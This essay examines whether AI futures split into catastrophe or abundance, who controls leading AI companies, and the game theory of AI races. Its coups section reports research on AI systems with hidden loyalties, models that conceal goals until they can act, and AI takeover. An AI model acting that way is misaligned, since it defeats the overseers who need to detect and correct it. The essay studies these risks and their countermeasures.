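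Another commenter defended a weaker version of Dichotomy, in which most things that could permanently keep us from the best futures would leave a world less than 10% as good, and such a world would count as an existential catastrophe. This may be true, but it changes what "catastrophe" means. By this definition, a peaceful, prosperous world permanently limited to 5% of its potential would be a catastrophe, and few people who hear warnings about AI have that in mind.

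### Surviving and flourishing

The main challenge to the two-outcome claim comes from Better Futures, a series of essays MacAskill and several co-authors published in August 2025. In the first, Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers. Surviving (S) is the chance that nothing this century locks in a future of almost no value. Flourishing (F) is how good the future will be on average in that case, as a share of the best that could realistically happen.

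He and the economist Phil Trammell define the terms in a supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). Extinction has a value of 0, and a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A future within 0.001 of zero counts as a failure to survive, even if some people are still alive in it. For instance, an AI might keep a few humans as we keep giant pandas, and fill the rest of the universe with things of no value.

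MacAskill's example uses an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, which he says is close to his own view:

| | S | F | S × F | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | – |
| Perfect survival | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Perfect flourishing | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Achieving perfect flourishing would add 36 times as much value as removing all risk of catastrophe. Raising flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would add as much value as removing that risk.

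In general, the ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), which is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. Within the range of estimates that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable, the ratio is only 1.9 when S is 0.65 and F is 0.5, but 9,801 when S is 0.99 and F is 0.01.

MacAskill acknowledges in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that the argument fails for anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely. How likely it has to be depends on F, the fraction of what is possible that survivors would achieve. Geoffrey Irving gives extinction about even odds. If he also thought that survivors would achieve 10% of what is possible, flourishing would offer nine times the gain that survival does, and survival would offer the larger gain only if its probability fell below 10%. But if he thought survivors would achieve 60%, survival would already offer the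 larger gain.

The two numbers may also be connected. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that we are equally likely to live in a well-run world or a badly run one. The well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of its potential if it avoided one. For the badly run world, the figures are 38% and 1%. If somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they saved the badly run world. They should therefore expect the world they saved to achieve only about 1.9% of its potential, rather than the 10% they would have expected beforehand.

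All of this concerns how much there is to gain. MacAskill thinks the weakest part of his case is whether anyone can improve flourishing. The model also can't refute the two-outcome claim by itself, because F is an average across surviving civilizations. A value of 10% could mean that every surviving civilization achieves a tenth of what is possible, or that one in ten achieves everything and the rest achieve almost nothing. The second case would be close to what the two-outcome claim predicts.

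### How abundance could miss most of what is possible

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what surviving futures would look like in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, happy and at peace, on an Earth where nature has recovered. "Eutopia" is their word for a future at least 90% as good as the best feasible one. They argue that common-sense utopia could fall far short of it, for reasons that might not bother anyone living there:

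- It might be too small. If more happy lives are better, a society that stays in one solar system wastes nearly everything it could have had.
- People might own huge numbers of digital beings and treat them as software, although those beings have moral status. Or they might give them votes and soon lose control to them, which would be terrible if human values matter most.
- People might be wrong about what makes a life go well. A world of blissful machines is wonderful if only pleasure counts and nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge do.
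- The first people to reach other stars might claim them all and use them badly.

They suggest that the value of the future might work more like multiplication than addition, so that one serious mistake ruins the rest. A person with good health, close friends and plenty of money can still have a miserable life because of severe depression. In their toy model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1, and the future's value is their product. Each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, about 7% as much.

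The graph for this model has a single peak near zero and a long, thin tail. If the model is roughly right, many abundant futures are much closer in value to extinction than to the best outcomes, and the two-outcome claim is wrong because there is no upper peak. But this result depends on the factors being independent. If a civilization wise enough to get one factor right usually got the others right too, there could be an upper peak.

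It also depends on a demanding view of ethics. On what MacAskill and Moorhouse call linear views, twice as many resources, used equally well, produce twice as much value. People might eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what is possible. Someone with a linear view should even prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system, a preference most people would find absurd.

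A natural response is that value has a ceiling and that common-sense utopia is already close to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most views with a ceiling are still hard to satisfy. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilizations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in proportion to what humanity adds, so the view works like a linear one.

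Suppose instead that the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, and that good and bad things count separately, each up to the same limit. If one happy star system gets us at least halfway to the upper limit, one miserable star system gets us at least halfway to the lower one. A single miserable system among 10²² happy ones would then remove at least half of the achievable value. The view becomes easier to satisfy if we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by happiness elsewhere, would have zero net value, and adding one happy star system would make it a mostly great future.

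These are serious problems, but rejecting the 0.001% gamble still seems more reasonable to many people than accepting it. MacAskill and Moorhouse say their own conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. In one of their examples, a person divides their confidence equally among three moral theories. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on two of them and 0.0001 on the third, a linear view, so its average value is about 0.53, which counts as mostly great. Other ways of comparing the theories give the linear view more influence, and philosophers disagree about which to use. Whether the graph has an upper peak therefore depends partly on a dispute in ethics that no discovery about AI would settle.

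### Would people steer towards a good future anyway?

A small target isn't necessarily hard to hit if people aim at it. Almost no arrangement of metal can fly, but airplanes are common because engineers aim for flight. MacAskill and Moorhouse open Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) with this comparison, then ask whether future people would aim at the best outcomes.

They doubt that most people will come to agree on what is best, even with superintelligent advisers. People today agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of them, disagreements about what to do next will matter more. Two people who start at the same place and walk ten meters are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. Many people also wouldn't want to act on conclusions they now find alien.

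Extreme wealth might not make people more generous, even though there is only so much a person can spend on their own comfort. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. And people who already have every ordinary luxury may still have selfish wants, such as a galaxy full of statues of themselves.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people with different values. For example, most people might be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. If the minority takes all the other galaxies, both sides get nearly everything they want. Trade works less well between two groups that each want every galaxy for a different purpose. It also fails if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values. Threats could ruin it too. Somebody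 who cares about animals might have to pay others not to torture animals, and if people carried out even a few threats, the harm could outweigh a great deal of good.

After considering these arguments, MacAskill estimated that a surviving civilization would achieve 5–10% of what is possible on average, up from his earlier estimate of below 1%. This change makes the two-outcome claim harder to defend, because trade can produce almost any percentage, depending on who controls what, which bargains they make, and how many threats they carry out.

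### Futures worse than extinction

The lower peak may not be a single peak either. Extinction scores zero, and a universe full of suffering would score lower. MacAskill and Assadi think there is no limit to how bad such a universe could be. One with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad.

Better Futures mostly leaves out futures worse than extinction. When a reader objected to this in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* in April 2026, Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill don't consider such futures very unlikely or unimportant, and had left them out to keep the argument focused. The surviving and flourishing model assumes that F, the expected value of the future if we survive, is positive. Suppose survivors have a 90% chance of a future worth 0.1 and a 10% chance of one worth −1, which is as bad as the best feasible future is good. F is then 0.09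 − 0.1, or −0.01, and raising the chance of survival would make the expected outcome worse.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that the far future would contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people whose lives were that bad could end them. The commenter made an exception for suffering created deliberately as a threat. But the argument assumes that the victims are able to end their lives. Farm animals can't choose to do so, and a digital being might not be able to if its owner controlled the computer it ran on.

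### Ordinary futures in between

People can imagine a middling result without a theory of cosmic value. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes several such results in its five scenarios, each of which has two endings. The scenarios vary in whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant developer or many competitors build the most advanced systems.

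In the scenario called Plateau, companies run short of good training data, and AI agents keep failing at long tasks. In one ending, a "bright winter," AI stocks crash but the technology remains useful, and by 2029 people think of it as one more tool. In the other, a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download. Hackers use it to cripple retailers, logistics networks and local governments, and countries respond with new defenses and a ban on publishing the largest models. Millions of people suffer from the disruption, but society survives it.

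Plateau already looks unlikely on its original schedule. It describes progress flattening and investment drying up by late 2026, but METR found that progress at Anthropic was speeding up that autumn. A plateau could still come later. But AGI never arrives in the "bright winter", so that ending doesn't show what AGI would lead to.

The Big AI scenario is a better test of the two-outcome claim, although its agents also fall short of AGI. In its darker ending, "silicon blackmail", five American firms control the agents that everyone else needs for work. American growth rises by a percentage point, shareholders and skilled users of AI do very well, and people protest in towns hit hard by automation. When the European Union tries to regulate the firms, they suspend their services there. In the milder ending, a European competitor and open models give people alternatives to the American firms.

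*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* also warns about rule by a small unelected group, which it says would be a bad future "even if we are materially well off". The author doubts that extreme inequality could last in a democracy, since voters would demand a share of the wealth, and worries more that AI could help a government stop being democratic. But the author thinks the most likely bad outcome is a "hot mess", in which no single event is to blame. In one version, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist attack leads the US government to keep the best models for itself, and China begins its own secret project. At that point neither country has suffered a catastrophe, but one of them then gains a temporary lead and is tempted to attack first.

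This example shows why a middling future may not stay that way. CFG's endings mostly stop around 2029, and a world that looks middling then could still reach either extreme by 2050. CFG also chose its scenarios partly for their variety, so the number of middling ones doesn't show how likely they are. The strongest counterexamples are middling but stable futures. A rich oligarchy with loyal AI police, or a world where people gradually lost their influence but kept their comforts, could last for a very long time.

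### Good for whom?

Whether there are two peaks also depends on whose good is on the scale. A person might care mainly about what happens to people now alive, or about the whole future, and the same event can look very different on each measure:

| Future | People now alive | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Everyone dies | None |
| Happy society that stays in the solar system | Excellent | Tiny on linear views, high on many others |
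| Permanent but comfortable oligarchy | Comfortable but unfree | Probably far below the best |
| Disaster with a full recovery | Terrible for many | Perhaps little changed |

If superintelligence arrives soon, people now alive could fairly plausibly fall into two main groups, those who die early and those whom better medicine keeps alive much longer. A 40-year-old might die in an AI takeover in 2030 or, if AI doubled the human lifespan, live well past 100. This picture mainly leaves out the many people whose lives would be neither short nor wonderful, such as somebody who lives to 85 on a small state income and has no say in how the country is run. How many people would live like that depends mostly on who controls the wealth.

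It is harder to defend the claim that outcomes form two peaks, catastrophe and abundance, when they are measured by long-run value. Two peaks are most plausible if value has a fairly low ceiling, suffering is rare, and most surviving civilizations end up reasonably free and happy. On a linear view of value, most of those civilizations would fall near zero, close to extinction, and the few better ones would be spread along the scale.

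A future that scores low on that scale could still be a very good one to live in. Moorhouse points out that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be wildly better than the world today, and that all of its joy and freedom would be real. Similarly, MacAskill thinks medieval peasants would probably regard today's rich countries as Cockaigne, the mythical land where nobody grew old and there was always enough to eat. Yet these countries are still very far from perfect.

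## How few people are making the decisions?

"A small number of identifiable people" could mean five or five thousand. To test the claim that only a few people are deciding, we have to identify who makes each decision, because the person who approves a new AI model is rarely the person who decides whether the law allows it.

### Who decides what

| Decision | Who formally makes it | Who else can get in the way |
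|---|---|---|
| What to train | Company executives, under a board | Chip and cloud suppliers, investors, research staff |
| When to release a model | Company executives, under a board | Regulators, courts, staff |
| What to disclose | Company executives, sometimes with officials | Legislators, courts, whistleblowers |
| Whom to supply | Company executives, within export rules | Governments, rival suppliers |
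| What to permit by law | Legislators, heads of government, regulators | Courts, voters |

Executives formally make most of the decisions in this table, and very few companies lead the field. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. Twenty months later, the strongest public models still come from those three. If ten people at each company have real influence over training and release, about thirty people make those decisions. The three companies' leaders gathered in one room for the White House accord of September 2026.

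Power is even more concentrated at some companies that are further behind in AI. Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the voting power at Meta, according to Webull, so he can win most shareholder votes even if every other shareholder opposes him.

### Who controls Anthropic?

Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic had to describe in detail who would control it. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, most of the control would go to the holders of two special shares, which carry no right to profits.

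Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove most of the company's board, four of seven directors according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. The trust has five positions, one of which was vacant at the time of the filing. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the four trustees in office were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

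The other special share belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. It carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else, including the election of the other three directors, and new stock can't dilute it. Ordinary shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%, and the filing warns that they generally can't change the result of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and can do so without giving up any of this control.

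A majority of the founders controls the votes of the founders' share. If they can't form a majority, those votes split in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes, so the ordinary shareholders decide the result. Four founders who agree can therefore fill three board seats. If the trustees also choose directors by majority, three of the four trustees can fill the other four seats, although one of those seats needs an additional approval. So about seven people could choose the whole board of a company that says it is working on a technology that might cause an existential catastrophe.

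The founders' control has no fixed end date. Their share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, so five would have to leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as leaving the trust in charge after that. Until then, he thinks, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees get a class of stock that votes only on limited matters. Before the offering, investors could overrule the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of them could abolish it, and AI Lab Watch had earlier doubted that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

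Choosing directors also gives the trustees only indirect influence over what an AI system may do. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. The board supervises the executives, who decide with their staff how to train, price and release Claude. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them and hope the new ones would overrule Amodei. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the original design gave the trustees advance notice of certain important board actions, though notice is useful only if they can act in time.

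Nobody has tested any of this in a crisis. The closest thing to a test happened at another company.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. The founders had designed the company this way to keep investors from controlling it. Microsoft had agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and computing credits but had no seat on the board. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. Three directors had resigned earlier in the year, leaving six, so four votes were enough to remove one.

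On November 17, four directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He learned of it five or ten minutes beforehand. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day, and investors began pressing for Altman's return.

Three days later, Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had helped dismiss Altman, signed the letter and apologized for his role. By November 22, Altman was chief executive again, under a new board that included only one of the four directors who had removed him.

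The four directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they had to reinstate him after about 97% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Microsoft had offered those employees jobs, and OpenAI was worth very little without them.

This counts against a simple version of the few-people claim, in which whoever holds the formal power decides. But it is weaker evidence that employees usually have a say. The letter was about who should run the company, and the staff never voted on which models to train or when to release them. Many of them also had money at stake, because Altman's dismissal had endangered a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Hundreds of people acting together got one man his job back. As concessions, he and Brockman gave up their board seats, and he agreed to an investigation. It concluded in March 2024 that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he then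 rejoined the board.

If Anthropic's trust ever tried to remove Amodei, its directors would presumably face the same problem. They might win if the staff thought he had become reckless, but would probably lose if the staff thought he was right.

### What if nobody needed the employees?

The OpenAI employees could win because the company needed them. Rulers likewise depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which limits their power. In a Forethought paper, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that once AI could do these people's work, it could remove this dependence in three ways, and that a small group could then seize a country, even an established democracy.

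The most obvious way to concentrate power is to replace people with AI systems that openly answer to one leader. This could happen without a plot. Suppose a country faces a war and rushes to replace soldiers with robots. The president argues that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and the developers train them to follow both the president and the law without specifying which takes priority. If the president later gives an illegal order, the robots might follow it where human soldiers would have refused. A coup wouldn't require automating the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units didn't intervene.

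AI systems might also be secretly loyal to someone. "AI-Enabled Coups" identifies the head of an AI company as the most worrying case, because once AI systems build their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next without any employee noticing. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it. But when the paper appeared in April 2025, such deception was crude and easy to discover, and it took enough technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. The paper predicts that this will change if AI takes over the work, though AI should also get better at finding hidden loyalties.

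The last way is for a few people to have much better AI than everyone else, which would not require robots in the army. High costs could reduce the number of leading companies, an intelligence explosion could put one of them far ahead, or a government could merge them into a single national project. Access could also shrink inside each company. Many employees now use the most capable models because they need them for research. If AI does the research, perhaps only a few executives will need access, and they can cite security as a reason to refuse everyone else. The paper estimates that by 2030 a company might afford to run millions or billions of AI workers, so one person could have more strategists, lawyers and programmers than any government.

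*AI Behind Closed Doors*, another paper from April 2025, describes a version that nobody intends, in which governments come to rely on advanced AI for critical functions until they can no longer easily overrule whoever runs it. A company could gain power over a state this way just by supplying the AI very well.

All of this assumes AI far more capable than anything available in 2025. It also assumes that the plotters' rivals lack equally good AI, which a rival company or another branch of government could use to look for hidden loyalties and defend against attacks. The authors accept that the danger is much greater if one project is far ahead, but they think the risk would still be serious with several comparable companies. A would-be dictator would also have to trust AI systems that might be hiding their real goals, and might lose power to them even if the coup succeeded.

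Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think countermeasures could make the risk of a coup very low if they start early. Outside experts could audit models for hidden loyalties, developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, and armies could buy AI from several independent suppliers so that no one person could command enough of it to seize power. A powerful leader might remove some of these protections, but that would at least alert other people.

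They also want companies to share their most capable systems with several independent groups. This is difficult because the abilities that make exclusive access dangerous are often ones nobody should release to the public.

### A secret shared by two companies and a government

A discovery about encryption in late 2026 shows how that conflict works in practice. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government and then worked with it on "what to disclose and when".

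The public learned that the weaknesses exist, pose no immediate threat, and don't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. It did not learn which algorithms are weak, how the models found the weaknesses, or exactly when. The two companies are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned.

Outsiders have had trouble working out how worried to be. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) recounts that US agencies put out two notices on December 2. Three federal bodies jointly reported no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They could both be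 accurate if an attack were still difficult but would be very damaging if it succeeded. A bank or a hospital can't check whether its own records are safe.

There are good reasons for the secrecy, since publishing a method of attack before people had replaced the weak algorithms would help thieves and spies far more than anyone else. Knowledge of the discovery also extends a little beyond two companies and one government. The United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Still, a few people decided how much to share about something that mattered to almost everyone who uses the internet, and they would have had the same control if their motives had been worse.

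The episode also shows the limits of that control. Two companies made the discovery separately, so neither could have kept it from the world by staying silent. They point out in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

### Who can get in the way?

Chinese companies have published AI models whose weights anyone can download, and the best of these are only months behind the leading American ones. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor all use them (covered by The Record in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). American firms like these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and good enough for the work. The chairs consider using them a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years.

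A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. American executives alone therefore can't decide what AI the world gets to use. They may still decide who gets the best AI first, which would matter most in an intelligence explosion. Downloadable models also come from a small number of developers, who could stop publishing them.

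The leading companies depend on suppliers too. Zinner reports that Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft, which already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, bought its stock in a private sale alongside the public offering. The stock doesn't let them vote on general matters, but their contracts with Anthropic govern when it can draw on financing, which deliveries trigger payments, and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these contracts to influence Anthropic's decisions about AI.

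Anthropic has plenty of money for now. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, and about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from the end of September 2026. Its longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so it needs its revenue to keep growing or investors to keep backing it. Even with enough money, it would be in trouble if chip deliveries stopped. Electricity is also a constraint, because planned data centers in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can currently support, according to International Energy Agency forecasts reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

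Suppliers weaken the claim that the heads of AI companies decide everything, but they don't add many decision-makers. A handful of firms make the most advanced chips and the equipment for producing them, and their executives are as identifiable as Altman or Amodei.

Counting voters adds far more people to the decision-makers. On November 3, 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centers in ten states and sided against the data centers nearly every time, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). The main complaints were about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so these votes are weak evidence of what people think about superintelligence.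 But they do show that ordinary people can block something AI companies want. The companies can look for another town, but each refusal delays them, and a hundred refusals might change their plans.

Courts and attorneys general can also intervene, though they have so far done less than the companies' critics hoped. Elon Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding agreement, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, so it didn't have to decide whether he was right. State attorneys general reached an agreement with OpenAI about its structure in October 2025. One critic of that structure told Fortune that if the terms got in the way of a stock market listing, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change them.

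Few of these people can decide what a company will do next, though most can delay or redirect its plans or make them more expensive. A town's residents, for example, can refuse to host a data center, but they can't make Google spend the money on safety research instead.

### Starting and stopping

The claim that a few people make the decisions is much stronger for starting something dangerous than for stopping it. Suppose that five companies could each build a system that might escape human control. If any one of them goes ahead, the system exists. If each has an 80% chance of holding back, and they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten companies, it is about 11%. Adding decision makers spreads power, but also makes it more likely that somebody does the dangerous thing.

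The executives of a single company might therefore be enough to cause a catastrophe, but they can't prevent one by themselves. Cornelia Walther (2026) similarly argues in *Tech Companies Can't Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone* that we can't rely on a handful of technology companies to prevent a disaster.

If one manufacturer supplied chips to all five companies, it could stop them all by refusing to deliver, and so could a government with authority over it. A few people could then stop the technology as well as start it, at least until somebody built another factory. This is why Aguirre's plan relies on the chip supply. Open-weight models limit what the plan could do, because even without new chips, people could keep running models they had already downloaded on chips they already owned.

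Neither kind of power is enough to bring about abundance. A company could invent a cure for cancer with a few dozen researchers and a lot of AI, but getting it to patients would still take regulators, factories, hospitals and somebody to pay for it, and any of them could delay it.

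## Can the leaders choose otherwise, or does competition choose for them?

The head of an AI company can order it to slow down, but skeptics of the choice claim argue that this would change very little, because a rival would overtake the company or its investors would replace the chief executive with a bolder one. Their argument is a structural explanation, which attributes an outcome to incentives and institutions and implies that different leaders would have produced much the same result.

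The threat from rivals constrains leaders more than the threat of being replaced. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Anthropic's founders are very hard to remove, so investors who disliked a slowdown couldn't easily replace them. But Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that stopped for half a year could lose its lead.

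### How a race wears away safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a simple mathematical model. It works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
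4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, even itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster is higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en).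 If that number is above 1, the teams choose complete safety.

The chances of disaster below come from setting μ = 1 in every formula, including the longer ones for better-informed teams. At that value, the least capable team could just match the most capable one by dropping every precaution while the other took them all.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
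|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity generally make a disaster more likely. However, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks to catch up. More surprisingly, the danger is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to cut corners. When every team's capability is known to all, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.1 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and there is a 90% chance of disaster.

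The leading AI companies are closest to this last case, since they can all try one another's products and compare test scores, and their leads are short. But nobody has measured μ for AI, and if skill mattered three times as much, the risk with two fully hostile and fully informed teams would fall from 67% to 30%. The model can therefore show which changes raise or lower the danger, but it can't estimate how large the danger is.

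"Racing to the Precipice" only partly supports the structural explanation. At the model's equilibrium, a team gains nothing by being more careful on its own, whoever leads it. But the enmity between teams depends partly on how much their leaders hate losing to one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that leaders could reduce this enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects, and could then agree to take more care than they would at the equilibrium.

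### Two companies and two games

The model doesn't include promises, so it can't tell us when one company should believe another's. A smaller example can. Two companies each decide whether to slow down or race, and the table gives your company's payoff:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Your company slows** | 4 | 0 |
| **Your company races** | 5 or 3 | 2 |

Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. If its rival slows down, a company gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better in both cases, so both companies race and get 2, when they could have had 4 if both had slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a company would race even if it were certain its rival would slow down. New leaders wouldn't help either, unless they valued the results differently.

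Now suppose racing alone is worth 3, perhaps because a company that rushes is likely to have a terrible accident. If p is the chance that the rival slows, slowing is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is better when p is above two thirds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. Two chief executives will both slow down if each thinks the other is 80% likely to do so, but they will both race if each thinks the chance is 50%. In a stag hunt, a leader known for keeping promises can therefore change the outcome.

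Trust is harder to sustain with more companies. If a company has four rivals and slowing is worthwhile only when all four slow, it needs to be about 90% confident in each of them to be about two-thirds confident in all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

In both games, a company that plans to race does better if its rival slows down (it gets 5 or 3 instead of 2), so it has a reason to call for a slowdown that it doesn't intend to join. Such calls are therefore weak evidence of what a company will do, which is why inspections matter more.

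A government can change the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, a fine worth between 1 and 2 points for racing would turn the game into a stag hunt, and a fine of more than 2 points would make slowing down the better choice whatever the rival did. Company heads who want to slow down but can't trust each other might sincerely ask for a law that binds them all.

Companies can also punish each other for racing if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose a company gains one point by racing while its rival slows, but the rival then races in every later round, so the first company loses two points each time. Slowing is then worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. But if AGI will soon give one company a decisive lead, nobody can punish the winner afterwards. People who believe the strongest version of the timing claim therefore have more reason to accept the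 structural explanation. This is awkward for the bifurcation thesis, which also needs the choice claim.

### Which game fits AI?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the usual argument for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes the payoffs it assumes. It argues that people overestimate what the winner would gain and underestimate the risks, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If this is right, racing isn't in anyone's interest.

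Much depends on how dangerous an executive thinks racing is. Suppose that racing alone wins a prize worth 6, unless it causes a disaster worth 0. At a one in six risk of disaster, racing alone is worth 5, and the executive is in a prisoner's dilemma. At a one in two risk, it is worth 3, and the game is a stag hunt. The game changes at a risk of one in three, where racing alone is worth 4, the same as mutual restraint. Two equally ambitious executives can therefore be in different games because they disagree about the risk. If one of them is sure to race, the other does best to race as well, so one unworried competitor is enough to start a race if it is close enough to win.

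The leading companies have many potential competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programs can't match the leading companies' computing power, so they matter much less than a single careless company among the leaders.

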